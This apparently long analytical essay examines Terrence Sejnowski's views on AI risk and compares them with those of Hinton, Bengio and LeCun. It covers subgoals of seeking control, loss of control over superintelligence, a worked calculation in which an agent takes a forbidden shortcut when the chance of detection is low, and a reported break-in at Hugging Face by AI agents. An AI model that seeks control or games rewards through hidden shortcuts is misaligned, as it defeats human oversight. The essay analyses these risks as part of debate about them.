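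The two remarks are compatible if one concerns the model's knowledge and the other concerns the conversation, whose aim and quality depend heavily on the user. They conflict only if readers take the mirror as an estimate of how capable the machines are, and on that question his 2024 remark has held up better than the 2022 abstract.

### An experiment with many questioners

The disagreement claim is still open, and researchers could settle it at moderate cost with a larger version of Sejnowski's rater test. They would recruit about 200 people with a wide range of ability, give them standard tests of reasoning and vocabulary, and ask them in advance how intelligent they think language models are. Everyone would use the same model under identical conditions, and the model would have no memory of earlier users. Each person would interview it for 20 minutes to find out how intelligent it is, then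 get its help with the same ten problems, all with definite answers. The researchers would present the problems as pictures or situations so that people had to describe them in their own words.

Raters who knew nothing about the questioners would score the model's replies for intelligence. Several raters would read each transcript, and each rater would read transcripts from many questioners, so that the analysis could separate the sources of disagreement:

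rating = overall average + questioner's effect + rater's effect + chance

To estimate the part due to chance, the researchers would submit some people's opening questions to the model several times, since its replies vary from run to run. If the raters' effects were much larger than the questioners', the disagreement over language models would lie mostly in the judging. Large questioner effects would favour Sejnowski, and the researchers would then compare them with the test scores. With 200 people, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.07, so a correlation of 0.2 would be distinguishable from chance. But it would mean that ability accounted for only 4% of the variation among questioners, too little to support the mirror claim. A correlation of 0.7 would support it, since ability would then account for about half the variation.

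A last step would test whether the advantage comes from the people or from their opening prompts. Half of the questioners, chosen at random, would repeat the exercise on new problems, using opening prompts written by the most successful questioners. If the gap between high and low scorers closed, the advantage would come from a way of writing prompts that anyone can copy. If it persisted, the advantage would come from what able people do next, such as noticing a weak answer and pressing the model on it. If the model solved as many of the marked problems for the weakest questioners as for the strongest, but the raters still preferred the replies to the strongest, then able people would be making the model sound more intelligent without making it right more often.

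## Sejnowski's case for caution without alarm

Sejnowski's calm about AI does not depend on the mirror hypothesis. By 2024 he was describing AI as superintelligent in some respects, so he needed other reasons for not fearing it. He gave most of them in a book published that year and in an interview about it. He calls for caution rather than alarm, and he acknowledges more dangers than his reputation as an optimist suggests.

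### His statements from 2018 to 2026

In his 2018 book, *The Deep Learning Revolution*, Sejnowski discussed the fears that followed AlphaGo's victory. He wrote that nuclear weapons and genetic engineering had also seemed to threaten humanity's existence, and that people had so far survived both. He considered recent advances in machine learning a modest threat by comparison and expected people to adapt to them too.

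He was more cheerful on 6 March 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. In the Salk Institute announcement of his paper, he compared language models to the Wright brothers' aircraft at Kitty Hawk, "off the ground, at low speeds". He said that getting there had been the hard part, and that incremental advances would now take the technology further than anyone could imagine. The only danger he mentioned in his own words was that a chatbot might mislead people who don't know how to use it, or draw them into disturbing conversations.

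Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest AI experiments. Sejnowski's fullest response is in *ChatGPT and the Future of AI*, which MIT Press published in October 2024. On 28 October the technology website Built In ran an extract, *Could AI Achieve Superintelligence?* (2024), in which he tells readers to move forward optimistically but to "expect surprises and prepare for unintended consequences". He had asked whether AI is an existential threat in his newsletter, *Brains and AI*, on 6 October, and he turned to regulation there on 24 November, under the subtitle "Balance Risks and Benefits". In his CXOTalk interview that year he still called himself an optimist. He thought people would solve the problems, but that it would be hard and take a long time.

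The claim that ChatGPT is "not a threat to humanity" comes from the producers' description of a podcast episode, Eye On A.I.'s *Is ChatGPT Conscious?*, released on 28 May 2026, and the words are not Sejnowski's. The claim is also only about ChatGPT, which the producers call an alien intelligence, and not about AI in general or future systems. The undated description of another programme, Closer To Truth's *Terrence Sejnowski on AI*, refers instead to "the dangers we must confront". Because summaries by hosts and producers can make him sound either untroubled or worried, the best guide to his view is what he wrote and said himself in 2024.

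### Guesses without data

Sejnowski discusses the size of the risk by citing a survey he credits to *The Economist*. In it, 15 AI experts and 89 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate predictions on matters such as elections and wars) estimated the chances of an AI catastrophe and of human extinction. The experts' estimates were almost ten times as high as the superforecasters', and they did not become less pessimistic when they learned what the superforecasters thought.

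Sejnowski argues that people can only report what they already believed about superintelligence, because nobody has any data on it. He compares this to debates about extraterrestrial life. Someone who starts at 10% and someone who starts at 1% will both keep their estimates if no evidence favours one over the other. On this argument, a government should not treat the 10% figure as a measurement.

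But the argument undermines the low estimates as much as the high ones. If there are no data, the superforecasters have nothing to apply their skill to either. Sejnowski can fairly say that nobody knows how large the risk is, but it doesn't follow that the risk is small. He also weakens his own explanation by adding that experts are gloomier than superforecasters about nuclear war too, despite 80 years of experience with the weapons. If a lack of data caused the gap, it should be narrower for nuclear war. He admits that the reason for the gap is still unclear. Experts may overrate the importance of what they study, or they may know something that generalists don't.

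### Planning without a pause

Sejnowski thinks that imagining the worst cases and preparing for them is probably a good idea. He would like people to imagine the best cases as well, since a superintelligence could improve health and wealth and help prevent disasters that humans cause. But he sees no need for a moratorium to do this. He writes in the Built In extract that many people are already thinking the scenarios through, and that no one is predicting an evil superintelligence will emerge within six months, the length of the pause proposed in the 2023 letter. If researchers in the West stopped, research would continue in many other countries.

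The first of these objections misses much of what the letter was for. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* quotes the letter's question about whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". The letter's supporters wanted time to make systems safer before anyone trained more powerful ones, not just time to think. They also don't have to believe that disaster is six months away, because precautions can make sense before a danger is imminent.

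His point about other countries is stronger, but it applies only to a pause that one side adopts alone. Sejnowski wants international treaties on AI, and if governments can agree on those, they might also be able to include a pause in one. He could answer that a ban on a particular weapon is easier to define and enforce than a ban on research.

He then argues from history that since people found a way to control nuclear weapons and are adapting to the internet, they "should be able to live with AI". This is a reasonable ground for hope, but surviving two technologies so far doesn't prove that humanity will survive a third. His account of the bomb is not very comforting either. He quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed it, telling a 1954 hearing that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it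 only after they have succeeded. Sejnowski offers this history as guidance, but supporters of a pause want to prevent exactly this order of events.

### Machines that go blank

In the CXOTalk interview, Sejnowski said that deep learning networks have no intrinsic goals of the kind humans have. Someone has to give a network its goal, which is typically to perform as well as possible on some class of problems. He also pointed out that ChatGPT "goes blank" when the user stops the conversation and does nothing until the next message arrives, whereas a person alone in a quiet room keeps making plans and remembering the past.

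He made these remarks while explaining how the programs work and where bias comes from, and did not present them as a proof of safety. Of his views, they bear most directly on the fear of a machine taking control, because a system that wants nothing and does nothing between questions has no reason or time to plot against people.

But Sejnowski does not expect these limits to last, or want them to. In the same interview he said that the next generation of models would have internal, self-generated activity, and that it was only a matter of time before engineers transferred it from the brain to AI. He thought a breakthrough might take ten or 20 years, and soon afterwards said "probably decades". He also told UC San Diego that language models need an equivalent of the hippocampus, the brain region essential for forming new memories, so that they can keep learning throughout their lives.

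His reassurance therefore applies to one stage of the technology, and the research he favours would end that stage. It already fits agents poorly, since they keep working between human messages, but the point about emptiness remains a fair description of an ordinary chatbot waiting for a question. He was still making that point in May 2026, according to the producers' description of the Eye On A.I. episode.

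### Faults that engineers can fix

When a viewer of the CXOTalk interview called AI a mirror of human biases, Sejnowski asked whether it would be easier to fix the language model or the human. The host, Michael Krigsman, chose the human. Sejnowski disagreed. He said of the model, "we engineered it, we can fix it", and argued that people rarely change their minds as they get older.

His example was face recognition, which had been much more accurate for white faces than for black ones because the training set contained far fewer black faces. Engineers can correct the data. They can also make fairness one of the program's goals, but then they have to decide how much it should count against performance. In symbols, with w as the weight given to performance:

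score = w × performance + (1 − w) × fairness

Sejnowski mentioned giving performance 50% or 90% of the weight. Suppose version A of a program scores 95 for performance and 60 for fairness, and version B scores 90 for performance and 85 for fairness.

| Weight on performance | Score of version A | Score of version B | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91.5 | 89.5 | A |
| 50% | 77.5 | 87.5 | B |

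The choice switches from one version to the other at a weight of about 83%. No amount of data can determine what the weight should be. Sejnowski said people make such trade-offs all the time without stating them, under the influence of their culture, but the designer of a program has to choose a number. Other people can then examine and dispute it, which is a real advantage over dealing with a prejudiced official.

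He also wants training to continue after a model's release, with rewards and penalties, much as parents correct a child. He said that teaching models to break math problems into steps had raised their performance from 20% to 80%, and he offered this as evidence that such training can change how a model works. Other programs could check facts and flag harmful output, which thousands of people were doing by hand.

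This is a good argument about faults that people can see and measure. It is less convincing for hidden ones, because engineers design the network and its training but do not choose the weights. Sejnowski had seen this with NETtalk, when three networks learned the same skill with completely different weights. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a United States Senate committee in July 2023 that many current systems, including language models, work on unknown internal principles, and that this creates severe problems for safety and regulation (Russell, 2023). Sejnowski agrees that the networks are hard to explain, but is less troubled by it. He told CXOTalk that brains can't explain themselves either, and that mathematicians and engineers are beginning to work out how information flows through the networks. That is true, but a company can run thousands of copies of a model with the same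 hidden fault, which could do more harm than one person whose mind nobody understands.

Engineers also have to find a fault before it does irreparable damage. Sejnowski came close to addressing this problem when he returned to the Wright brothers in the CXOTalk interview. In 2023 he had said that getting off the ground was the hard part. In the interview he said that the hardest part of making aviation safe was learning to control the aircraft so that it didn't crash. He said AI was at the same stage, but might need only 10 or 20 years instead of 100.

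The later version is a much better argument for caution because it treats control as the main task still to be done. But early plane crashes killed few people at a time, and engineers could learn from each one. The comparison with aviation does not show that AI accidents will always be small enough to learn from. Sejnowski also expected mostly incremental advances over the next ten years, though he said a breakthrough might come. The rise in scores on FrontierMath's hardest problems between 2025 and 2026 was hardly incremental.

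### The dark side

Sejnowski thinks AI calls for care because its effects are unpredictable. In the Built In extract, he writes that no one can imagine the long-run consequences of introducing language models into society, just as no one in the 1990s could imagine how the internet would change daily life. The internet's architects hoped for a purer form of democracy and did not foresee fake news, echo chambers, or the use of propaganda and advertising as weapons. When his host, Krigsman, called him a prophet, Sejnowski answered that he was probably no better than Krigsman at predicting the future, and perhaps worse.

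He did not expect an easy solution to deliberate deception either. In the CXOTalk interview he called misinformation on social media a very difficult problem and described detecting manipulated data as an "arms race". He thought better ways of tracing where information comes from would help, but the public would also have to become better at judging what it reads.

In the book, Sejnowski treats AI weapons as a fact of the near future. He writes that AI has already beaten the best human fighter pilots in dogfights, and that in the next global conflict pilots will fly alongside swarms of autonomous drones. The drones will scout ahead, map targets, jam enemy signals and launch airstrikes, while language models keep the pilot "in the loop". This comes just after he asks who would benefit if Western researchers slowed down, so it is partly an argument for keeping up with rivals. But he is also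 predicting that partly autonomous machines will kill people in war. The human check he mentions would depend on the accuracy of a language model's reports to the pilot about what the drones were doing.

Sejnowski makes his most serious concession near the end of the extract, where he writes that the new age will have a "dark side", just as physics produced atomic bombs of "Promethean destructive power". He doesn't say what the equivalent in AI would be, but if he means the comparison seriously, he accepts that AI could contribute to killing people on the scale of whole cities. An atomic bomb goes off because people decide to use it, though, so the comparison covers terrible human uses of AI but not a machine that acts against everyone's wishes, which many of his more alarmed colleagues fear.

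He has been less consistent about the smaller dangers of talking to chatbots. In 2023 he warned that they could disturb their users emotionally. In the CXOTalk interview he cited a study in which most people preferred an AI psychiatrist to a human one, and he explained that the AI would respond objectively and not judge them. Later experiments on sycophancy, in which models told people what they wanted to hear about their quarrels, cast doubt on that objectivity. But in the interview he immediately added that there would be bad unintended consequences as well as good ones, so people had to be careful.

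### Jobs, rules and machine consciousness

Sejnowski told CXOTalk that "in the short run, you're not going to lose your job", but that the job would change because people would have new tools and need new skills. He suggested that learning to use the tools well takes perhaps 100 hours, compared with the 10,000 it takes to become an expert. He recommended free online courses, including one he teaches with Barbara Oakley on how to learn.

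Sejnowski used medicine as his example of a job that changes. A program listens to a consultation and writes the summary, so the doctor can look at the patient instead of the screen and doesn't have to finish the notes late at night. The doctor still checks the result. Sejnowski expected such systems to take decades to spread through health care, because medicine is conservative and the systems have flaws. This is a plausible picture of what happens to people who already have a profession, but it mostly leaves out people looking for their first job, whom employers can decline to hire without dismissing anyone.

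His views on regulation are less detailed. He supports domestic rules and international treaties, and the subtitle of his newsletter post on the subject suggests that he would weigh risks against benefits rather than try to remove every risk. That principle is sensible, but it doesn't settle how to weigh a small chance of an irreversible disaster against large everyday benefits, which is the subject of much of his disagreement with more alarmed researchers.

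Sejnowski told CXOTalk that ChatGPT does not have an internal life. The producers of Eye On A.I. say he discusses the constant, self-generated flow of thought "that defines consciousness". He also expects engineers to build self-generated activity into AI one day. If that flow is his definition of consciousness, he would need a further requirement to deny that such an AI was conscious. The fly he described at MIT suggests one, a body that the creature has to keep alive.

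### Who denies intelligence and fears superintelligence

The Built In extract opens with the accusation that some of those who worry most about superintelligent AI are "the same ones who deny that large language models are intelligent". The accusation applies only to some of them, and the extract names nobody.

The charge does not fit the best-known alarmed researchers. Nathan Gardels, editor-in-chief of the magazine *Noema*, writes that Hinton had an "epiphany" when GPT-4 came out that led him to leave his research post. Hinton became alarmed because the model's abilities impressed him. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) criticises Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, for almost the opposite fault, being deeply invested in the idea that their creations' abilities have no limit.

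Nor does it fit Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that superintelligence would kill everyone. On the book's website, they call chatbots "a pit stop along the way" to the systems they fear (*Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*) and point out that machines once couldn't draw, talk or write code, and now can (*But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*). They take language models seriously as a sign of progress. Russell's testimony likewise attributes the risk of extinction to future systems that may exceed human abilities in every relevant respect.

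Hofstadter looks like a better candidate, but he held the two views at different times. He called GPT-3 clueless in 2022, and came to fear that AI would soon eclipse humanity when he changed his mind about the technology. The psychologist Gary Marcus comes closer. He signed the 2023 letter and has long denied that language models understand what they write, but he worries mainly about misinformation and unreliable systems, not superintelligence, so he fits only half of the charge. The computer scientist Cal Newport doesn't fit it at all. In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he rejects the prospect of superintelligence and blames the laboratories for the harm they do in pursuing it.

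Someone can doubt that language models are intelligent and still fear AI without contradicting himself. He might think that language models are a dead end but that a different design will have the abilities they lack, or that the money and talent drawn in by chatbots will produce that design sooner. Sejnowski, by contrast, grants that AI is in some ways superintelligent but is not alarmed, which is consistent if danger requires goals as well as knowledge.

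### Public statements on AI risk

There is no known report that Sejnowski signed any of the main public statements on AI risk between 2023 and 2026. His published objections to a moratorium make it unlikely that he signed the 2023 letter, but it drew tens of thousands of signatures, and only a search of the full lists could rule it out. Calls for a moratorium surged again in 2025, and Hinton signed one of the petitions, according to Metro Silicon Valley's *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*.

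In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, coordinated a one-sentence statement that calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't mention a pause. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it, but explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction, and that he considered the danger worth taking seriously "but not something to panic over". Sejnowski could have said much the same, so the apparent absence of his name is weak evidence of how far he differs from those who signed.

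## The case for greater alarm, and the case for less

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Like Sejnowski, they had kept working on them when most of their colleagues thought the subject hopeless. Hinton and Bengio now believe that AI might destroy humanity, LeCun thinks this fear is misplaced, and Sejnowski's view lies in between. A background in neural networks therefore doesn't determine how dangerous a researcher thinks AI is.

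### Hinton's argument

Hinton's case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Engineers can copy a digital network and pool what the copies learn, so such networks may come to surpass brains.
2. A system that pursues goals will form subgoals, and gaining control is a useful subgoal for almost any purpose.
3. There is almost no example of a less intelligent party reliably controlling a far more intelligent one.
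4. People therefore can't count on controlling a superintelligent AI, and its makers have to ensure in advance that it has no motive to harm them.

The claim about copying comes from the way engineers train networks. After each batch of examples, the training method calculates a *gradient*, which lists how a small change in each weight would affect the error. In a talk reported by Buntz (2024) in *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI*, Hinton explained that identical copies of a network can study different data and average their gradients, so that every copy learns from all the data. If one copy calculates that a weight should rise by 0.4 and another that it should fall by 0.1, both raise it by 0.15. The copies remain identical, so they can repeat the process with the next batch. With thousands of copies, Hinton said, a system could take in thousands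 of times more knowledge.

People can't do this, because no two brains have the same connections, just as no two of Sejnowski's NETtalk networks had the same weights. They pass on what they know through speech and writing, which is far slower. Hinton is right about how training works, though "thousands of times" is an upper limit, since copies that study similar data learn much the same things. Sejnowski would probably accept Hinton's premise, because he already considers AI superintelligent in how much it knows.

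A subgoal is a step towards another goal, such as getting to an airport in order to reach another continent. Money, computing power and protection from shutdown help with nearly any goal, so a capable planner might pursue them without being told to. Hinton also expects competition between AI systems to favour those that acquire the most resources. None of this requires malice. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports his worry that an AI might come to treat people as "an obstacle to getting what it wanted".

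The original goal doesn't have to arise inside the machine, either. Bengio told The New Yorker Radio Hour in 2023 that a program called Auto-GPT had turned ChatGPT, which had little or no agency, into something that created its own subgoals from a goal a person had typed. But every system won't necessarily seek control just because control is useful. An AI with a narrow task, a short deadline and a heavy penalty for exceeding its authority may have nothing to gain from it. Hinton's premise is most plausible for capable agents with long, open-ended tasks.

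*Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* quotes a June 2026 podcast in which Hinton asks how many cases people know of a less intelligent thing controlling a much more intelligent one. He told Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*, that he doesn't expect people to keep control of AI systems "in the simple way of just outthinking them". In another interview, reported in the Israeli outlet Srugim's *אבי הבינה המלאכותית" מזהיר*, he says that if AI were as far above people as people are above chickens, it would be too late to ask how to stop it, and the useful question would be how to make sure beforehand that it didn't want to get rid of people.

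Hinton bases his remedy on an apparent exception, the mother who looks after a much less capable child. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026), he wants developers to build AI systems that "really care about us" and keep caring even if they can rewrite their own programs. Nobody has shown how to do this reliably.

The lack of examples is weaker evidence than it sounds. AI companies design their models, choose what they learn and test them before release, none of which chickens did with people. This gives humans an advantage, but an uncertain one, because engineers can't tell from a network's weights what goals it will pursue.

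### Bengio: acting before the evidence is in

Bengio's case depends less on a prediction. In the 2023 interview he called the loss of control over future AI "a risk we don't understand well enough", and pointed out that he and Hinton said the opposite of what LeCun said about it. He treated this uncertainty as a reason to act. In January 2025 the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that he chairs, described the difficulty as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt useless measures, but those that wait for strong evidence may be unprepared.

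A simple calculation shows why precise odds may not matter:

benefit of a precaution = reduction in the probability of disaster × size of the loss

Suppose a precaution halves the risk of a disaster that would do 1,000 times as much harm as the precaution itself. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should expect the precaution to prevent 50 times as much harm as it causes, and someone who puts it at 1% should expect it to prevent five times as much. Both should take the precaution. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should not, because they should expect it to prevent only half as much harm as it causes. This assumes the precaution works. A pause that hands the lead to a more reckless rival could increase the risk, and then no estimate of the danger would justify it.

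Bengio also argued that knowing how to build safe AI would not be enough. Laboratories might choose the safe design, but anyone with enough computing power could choose the dangerous one. In an invented example, if 50 developers each independently had a 98% chance of choosing the safe design, the chance that at least one would not is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. That chance rises quickly with the number of developers. His model for dealing with this risk is nuclear arms control, in which rivals cooperate because each wants to avoid a catastrophe.

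By 2025 Bengio was also proposing a technical alternative, which he and his colleagues described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their "Scientist AI" would explain observations and estimate how likely a statement is to be true, but would not pursue goals in the world. It could help researchers and estimate the danger of actions proposed by other AIs, so that an action went ahead only if the estimate was low enough. Sejnowski is reassured that today's networks have no goals but expects engineers to add them, whereas Bengio wants to deliberately build far more capable systems without goals.

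Bengio and Hinton differ mostly in temperament. In TRT World's *Scientists warn of AI dangers but disagree on solutions*, Bengio called himself "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, but described Hinton as the pessimist and himself as more of an optimist.

### LeCun: the wrong machine, and a safer one

LeCun, whose early network for reading postcodes appeared in the first volume of Sejnowski's journal, believes that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him as calling them "not a viable path". He argues that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world, and he supports this with a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. At about two megabytes a second, the child's eyes have sent the brain

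16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A child takes in about as much data through sight as there is in all the text used to train a large language model, which a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read. Yet the child can clear a table, while a language model has never had to learn what happens when a glass tips over. The comparison is suggestive, but counting bytes exaggerates the importance of sight. Blind children grow up just as intelligent, although they can also explore the world with their hands.

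LeCun puts great weight on that kind of exploration. Hinton rejects the idea that a system has to act physically on the world to understand it. "That's awfully tough on astrophysicists," he said in a 2023 interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?* (2023), since they can't act on black holes. This argument is only partly convincing. Astrophysicists don't need to handle every object they study, but they spent their childhoods pushing, dropping and breaking things before they learned any equations.

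For the machines that he thinks will replace language models, LeCun proposes an *objective-driven* design. The system would use a learned model of the world to predict the results of several possible plans, and would then choose the plan with the lowest total cost:

total cost = cost of failing at the task + cost of each predicted harm

Designers would fix the second part, the guardrails, in the machine's architecture. A kitchen robot holding a knife as a child runs past might give carrying on a penalty of 1 for the task and 100 for the danger, and waiting penalties of 3 and 0. Waiting has the lower total, so the robot waits. The guardrail applies to every plan the robot considers, whereas a language model has only learned in training to avoid certain kinds of answer. But the robot is only as safe as its predictions and its list of harms, because a harm left off the list adds no penalty.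 LeCun expects engineers to improve such systems step by step, as they did jet engines. Sejnowski makes a similar comparison with the early aeroplane.

LeCun also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that evolution gave humans and other animals a drive to survive, and gave social species such as ours a drive to dominate as well, but that AI has no such history. Hinton accepts the evolutionary part of this argument, and Fortune (2026) describes him tracing tribalism and loyalty to strong leaders to human evolution. But his argument about subgoals is meant to hold without any inherited drive, and if he is right about competition between AI systems, they might yet develop such a drive themselves.

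Hinton and LeCun propose similar remedies. When Hinton suggested giving AI "maternal instincts" in August 2025, LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of what he had been recommending for years, and he named empathy and submission to humans as two of the guardrails he would build in. They disagree about how hard such guardrails would be to build, and about what happens when somebody builds an AI without them. LeCun says better-behaved and more capable AI systems would stop it, much as police stop criminals. In a panel discussion that Egan reported on, Hinton said of cyberattacks that "the attacker only needs to be successful once", while the defender has to succeed every time. LeCun's solution works better against threats that do limited damage before the defenders respond.

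### Sejnowski between them

| | Hinton | Bengio | LeCun | Sejnowski |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | AI that outthinks people and seeks control | Capable agents that anybody could build | A few companies controlling AI | Misuse and unforeseen effects |
| Best hope of safety | Make AI care about people | Build AI that explains but does not act | Fix guardrails in the design | Find faults and correct them |
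| Slowing down | In favour | In favour, for the most powerful systems | Against | Against a moratorium |

Sejnowski shares the alarmed researchers' respect for language models. He doesn't think they are a dead end, and he describes their knowledge as superhuman, much as Hinton might. He draws a different conclusion from Hinton because he regards a system with great knowledge but no goals or inner life as a tool.

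Sejnowski and LeCun name similar gaps in language models. Sejnowski lists goals, lasting memory and self-generated activity, and LeCun lists planning, memory and a grasp of the physical world. But LeCun wants to replace language models with a different kind of machine, while Sejnowski speaks of adding features of the brain to existing models. LeCun would also build safety in before the machine acts, whereas Sejnowski's "we engineered it, we can fix it" depends on someone finding the fault afterwards and still having time to correct it. On regulation, Sejnowski is closer to Bengio because he supports international treaties. LeCun opposes regulating AI research and would regulate only how AI is used.

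Hinton, too, thinks people may learn from an accident. Portfolio's *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól* (2026) reports that he compared the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. He thought a "Chernobyl" might follow within about a year, such as an attack that blacks out a power grid or paralyses the financial system for a week. He expected that the world would recover and most political leaders would finally take notice. In Sejnowski's history of aviation, crashes similarly came first and safety later. But Hinton also fears a later accident from which nobody recovers.

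If Hinton and Sejnowski have debated the danger of AI in public, the exchange is not well known. Sejnowski called Hinton "my friend and collaborator" in Radiolab's *The Alien in the Room* (2025), but he was talking about their work in the 1980s. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who shared a panel with Hinton in August 2026, said something close to what Sejnowski might have said there. According to Egan, she objected to both "doomerism" and "total utopian talk", and said that AI, like every tool, is a double-edged sword.

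### Goals, forecasts and slowing down

Sejnowski and Hinton disagree most sharply over whether a lack of intrinsic goals makes a system safe. Sejnowski says networks have no such goals. In *Living with Alien Beings*, the summary of a talk at MIT, Hinton disputes the idea that AI systems cannot have "genuine desires". In June 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, that "they're already conscious". Sejnowski denies that ChatGPT has any inner life. But Hinton could be wrong about consciousness and still be right about danger, because his argument about control applies to any system that pursues a goal effectively, wherever the goal came from. Sejnowski's reassurance holds only if goals that people supply are much less dangerous than a machine's own goals.

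Hinton and Sejnowski also disagree about the value of forecasts, though less than one might expect. Egan gives Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity as 10% to 20%. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* puts his estimate at 20%, but for catastrophic outcomes within 20 years, a broader claim. The headline of an interview by Alpañés, *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (21 October 2026), quotes him as giving a figure of 1%. A month later he told Kennedy that there was a "significant chance", so the headline is poor evidence that he had become less worried. Srugim reports Hinton's caveat that such figures are largely intuition, and Sejnowski says much the same.

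Hinton nevertheless thinks the numbers are useful as a warning. Ajker Patrika, a Bengali-language newspaper, reports an interview with The Guardian in which he said that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had objected that a number isn't scientific merely because a scientist says it, and that such predictions do harm. Huang sells the chips that AI runs on, but his point about science is correct. The decision about the bus is also easier than the one about AI, because a passenger who refuses to board can usually take another bus, and she doesn't have to give up new medicines or worry that a rival will get ahead.

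Sejnowski's objection to slowing down is that research would continue elsewhere if Western researchers stopped. Hinton told Kennedy that he wasn't convinced by the similar argument that a careful company should keep going in case China gets there first. He would rather slow everyone down, and he does not want AI systems to start developing their own successors without adequate rules and safeguards. Portfolio reports that he supports a plan, backed by Finland's president and 32 other countries, for compulsory testing, independent evaluation and shared standards for the most advanced models. Sejnowski's support for treaties suggests that he could accept most of that plan, but he and Hinton would still disagree about whether companies should slow down before governments agree on it.

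## Whether systems without goals of their own can be dangerous

Sejnowski's remarks to CXOTalk suggest an argument that language models are safe because they have no goals:

1. A neural network has no goal until someone gives it one.
2. A language model does nothing between messages and has no inner life.
3. It is therefore a tool, and what it does depends on the people who build and use it.
4. A tool can do harm through misuse or a fault, but it can't turn against people.

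He doesn't state the last step, but without it the others offer no protection against a machine that escapes human control.

If Hinton is right, where a goal came from matters much less for safety than how a system behaves once it has the goal. A guided missile has no wish to hit its target, but it is still dangerous to anyone nearby. Sejnowski gives a better example in *Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test*, where he calls AlphaGo creative because it discovered moves outside human experience. Its engineers gave it the goal of winning but not the moves. A surprising move in Go is harmless, but an equally inventive program connected to the internet might find an action that its makers would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

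A simple rule for choosing between plans shows how this could happen without malice:

expected score = chance of success × reward − chance of detection × penalty

Suppose someone gives an agent an impossible task. An honest attempt scores 0. A forbidden shortcut has a 5% chance of earning a reward of 1, so without a penalty its expected reward is 0.05, and the agent takes it. If its makers would catch it one time in ten, the penalty has to exceed 0.5 before honest failure becomes the better choice. They could instead give the agent 0.1 for reporting that the task is impossible. Real agents don't necessarily calculate like this, but training that rewards only results also encourages them to take such shortcuts.

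Sejnowski's point that ChatGPT goes blank between messages is stronger, because a pause after every reply lets a person check it. But the pause comes from the software around the model, which waits for someone to type. An agent's software instead feeds the result of each action back to the model to get the next one.

### The plan for artificial general autonomy

Later in his paper, Sejnowski proposes giving language models much of what they lack. He calls the aim *artificial general autonomy*, meaning a machine that can act and sustain itself in the world, as animals do. He compares human verbal intelligence to the tip of an iceberg, most of which is the computation that keeps a person stable and alive.

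Sejnowski starts by comparing a loop in language models with one in the brain. A language model produces a word, adds it to its input and produces the next. In the brain, the cortex sends signals to the basal ganglia, a group of deeper structures, which send signals back. This loop generates sequences of movements and thoughts. The basal ganglia also learn from dopamine which actions lead to reward, and favour those actions. Sejnowski would add this kind of reward learning to the model's loop.

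One standard way to combine prediction with reward is to multiply the probability of each continuation by exp(value), where value reflects the likely reward, and then rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model that only predicts text would follow a failed attempt with "I give up" 70% of the time and "I'll try another way" 30% of the time. If training gives these continuations values of 0 and 2, the multipliers are 1 and about 7.4, and the probabilities become 24% and 76%. The network still produces one word after another, but it now usually persists after a failed attempt.

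Reward learning is one of seven improvements in the plan.

| Improvement | What it would add | How far AI systems had it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and motivation | Reward learning, with counterparts of the brain systems that manage energy, sleep and stress | Widely, for goals that come from training and instructions, but with nothing like hunger or sleep |
| Long-term memory | A counterpart of the hippocampus, so that the system keeps learning from experience | Partly: agents write notes and read them later, but their weights normally stay fixed during use |
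| Continuity | Signals that last for different lengths of time, so that it can return to a thread after an interruption | Much improved: agents work on a project for hours or days, though they may drift from it |
| Senses | Direct experience that ties words to things | Partly: models interpret pictures and computer screens |
| A body | Coordinated control of many joints and muscles | Probably the least advanced: in 2023 robots were far from matching animals |
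| Self-reliance | Survival in uncertain surroundings without a constant supply of selected data and help from programmers | Partly: agents find ways round obstacles, but people provide the computers and power |
| A longer childhood | Slow development in stages, to reach human levels of *alignment*, or agreement with human values | Little: developers train models in stages and correct them, but not through years of social life |

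The entries on the senses and the body need some qualification. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. These are the company's own figures, and a screen shows a model only a small part of the world.

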